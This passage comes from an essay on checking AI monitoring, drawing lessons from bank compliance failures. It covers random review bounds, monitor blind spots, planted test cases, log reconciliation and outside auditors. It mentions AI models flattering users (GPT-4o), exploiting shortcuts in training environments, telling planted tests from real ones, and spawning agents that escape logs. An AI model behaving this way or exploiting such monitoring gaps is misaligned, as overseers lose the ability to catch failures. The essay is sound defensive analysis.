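Dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, here 3/150, or 2%. Anywhere from zero to about 300 failures may therefore remain among the 15,000. The result means only that if there were more than about 300, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in 20.

Tighter bounds are expensive. The hours below assume 20 minutes for each review.

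| Random cases reviewed, no failures found | 95% upper bound | Failures that may remain | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | about 300 | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | about 150 | 100 |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | about 30 | 500 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 15 | 1,000 |

(The approximation slightly overstates the last two bounds, because such large samples cover a good part of the 15,000 cases.)

A small sample can be enough to reveal a large problem. In U.S. Bank's 2009 test, 17 of 47 cases led to suspicious activity reports. If those cases were a random sample of the cases just outside the bank's caps, the 95% interval for the true share that would lead to reports is roughly 24% to 50%. Even at the low end, about one in four extra reviews would have produced a report. If the officer's figure of 26% was correct instead, the interval would be about 15% to 40%, which would still justify reviewing more cases.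 U.S. Bank abandoned its tests because it lacked staff, not because the samples were too small to act on.

That interval applies only to cases near the caps. In another invented example, a monitor gives each case a risk score from 0 to 100 and flags those that score 80 or more. It detects most kinds of failure but cannot detect one kind, so it gives those cases very low scores.

| Score | Cases passed | Failures | Share |
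|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 79 | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 10 to 69 | 4,500 | 45 | 1% |
| 0 to 9 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

A sample of 150 cases from the top row would contain about 15 failures. If the developer applied that 10% rate to all 15,000 passed cases, it would expect 1,500 failures, but there are only 195. If it instead lowered the threshold to 70, it would catch 50 more failures but still miss 145. Most of those are of the kind the monitor can't recognise, and reviewing more cases from the top row would never reveal that kind.

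A random sample of 150 from all the passed cases would contain about two failures on average, one of them typically from the bottom row. It would have about a 14% chance of containing none. A developer therefore needs both samples, one from near the threshold to help set it and one from all the passed cases to look for blind spots.

Random review also fails if reviewers don't recognise the problems they see. ING's staff dismissed 49 alerts about one company, and a reviewer who liked flattery might have approved GPT-4o's answers. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, finding none in a sample of 150 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 4% rather than 2%, or about 600 cases. Checking a coding agent's work is harder still, because agents can write more code than anyone has time to read.

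Some failures are too rare to find reliably by reviewing random cases. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000. Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations would be enough to describe them well. Any bound on the failure rate also applies only to the version of the model that produced the cases, so reviewers have to start again after a major update.

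### Planting cases with known answers

Overseers can plant examples of rare failures and count how many the monitor catches, instead of waiting for real ones. A single dummy customer would almost certainly have exposed the flaw in Starling Bank's sanctions filter. The flaw lasted for years, partly because a lack of alerts looked normal. SpecBench's hidden tests check coding agents in a similar way, since the researchers know what a correct program should do.

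OpenAI could have tested GPT-4o by describing a terrible business plan and checking whether the model praised it. The company knew enough to think of this test, because its own rules already discouraged flattery. Matching each rule to a test would have shown that the one on flattery had none. TD Bank finally learned how large its monitoring gap was through a similar comparison.

If a monitor catches 90 of 100 planted failures, its recall for failures of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. Planting failures gives a direct estimate of recall, unlike random review, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure someone thought to plant. If half of the real failures are of another kind and the monitor catches only 10% of those, its recall across all real failures is about 50%.

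Most of the effort goes into writing good cases and checking their answers. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to alter tests so that the tasks became impossible, then checked that both the original solution and an empty one failed. They removed the altered tasks that didn't pass this check, which made up 8.8% of one set of software projects and 3.4% of another. They couldn't run the check on the puzzles, which had no standard solutions. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns evaluators of AI models to watch for loopholes in the tasks.

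Planted cases also lose their value if a model can tell them apart from real ones, or if they end up in its training and become a target. They may also be too easy. Anthropic checked its simulated computers for shortcuts before training models in them, but the older models it used for the checks weren't capable enough to find some of the shortcuts. It also improved its checks over time without rechecking the environments it had already approved. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the shortcuts when they get more computing time and better instructions.

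### Checking that everything reaches the monitor

A monitor can't flag work it never receives. OpenAI says it monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, such as running commands or browsing the web, both inside the company and for customers. A bank would test a claim like this by reconciliation, and an AI developer could do the same by comparing the monitor's records with an independent record of the same work, perhaps from the billing system or the system that assigns computing time.

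This safeguard takes fairly few resources to run, because software can compare complete records every day and people need to look only at the differences. More resources are needed to build a second record that doesn't depend on the first and to give someone time to investigate mismatches. Metro Bank had a folder full of rejected records, but nobody had the job of explaining them.

Metro's later daily count left out accounts that its database never sent, and a developer could make the same error by counting only the sessions its logging software recorded. For example, if an agent can start other agents, the log might include only the first, and the totals would still agree.

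Complete records can still contain wrong or missing values, as the Commonwealth Bank's blank account types show. A similar error affected published tests of Claude models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, ran some tests meant to measure the models without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The testers left the thinking setting blank, and a change in Anthropic's software made the newest models think whenever it was blank. Anthropic explains that earlier system cards therefore labelled some results "without thinking" when the models had been thinking. Checking the settings in the records of the finished runs, rather than in the instructions for them, would have caught this.

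Reconciliation would not have helped with GPT-4o, because no data was missing. It also can't correct a deliberate exclusion if people leave the same items off both lists. TD's managers knew that domestic ACH payments went unmonitored, and a daily check limited to the payment types they had chosen to cover would have found nothing wrong.

### Testers whom the owners don't control

All of these checks require someone to act on bad news. At U.S. Bank, the tester managed the monitoring software himself, and TD's model validators had too little influence. OpenAI's expert testers had no metric for flattery and could not stop the launch. The company has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative. That gives testers' doubts more weight, but OpenAI still decides whether to launch.

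Outside testers have found problems that AI developers missed. According to Anthropic, external evaluators caught several recent incidents involving its models that its own evaluations did not. Similarly, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, found compliance failures that the Commonwealth Bank had missed.

An outside evaluator can still depend on the company it examines. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally in early 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, and had no right to approve the public report. But METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the exercise wasn't designed to hold them firmly to account. Until a company had approved the use of its confidential information, it could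 withdraw without any announcement. It could also have such information removed, and METR explicitly mentioned this only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR also needs good relations with the companies for its future work. It writes that this influenced how it designed the exercise and how hard it resisted removals. It also says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but a tester with a legal right to the information would have less need to accommodate the companies.

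Legal authority isn't enough either. The OCC's examiners at U.S. Bank and AUSTRAC's inspectors at the Commonwealth Bank had it, but both at first missed problems that continued long after their visits. Testers also need time, technical skill and the raw records, so they don't have to rely on what the company chooses to show them.

Outside audits have considerable drawbacks. A developer has to give auditors access to unreleased models and confidential data, which creates security risks, and may have to postpone a release while they work. Someone also has to pay skilled auditors, preferably from a budget that the developer can't cut after a bad result. Still, outside auditors would probably have cost U.S. Bank far less than the $613 million its parent company later paid.

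A developer can get some of this protection at lower cost by fixing the number of random reviews in advance and letting only people outside the product team reduce it. U.S. Bank's threshold tests had neither safeguard.
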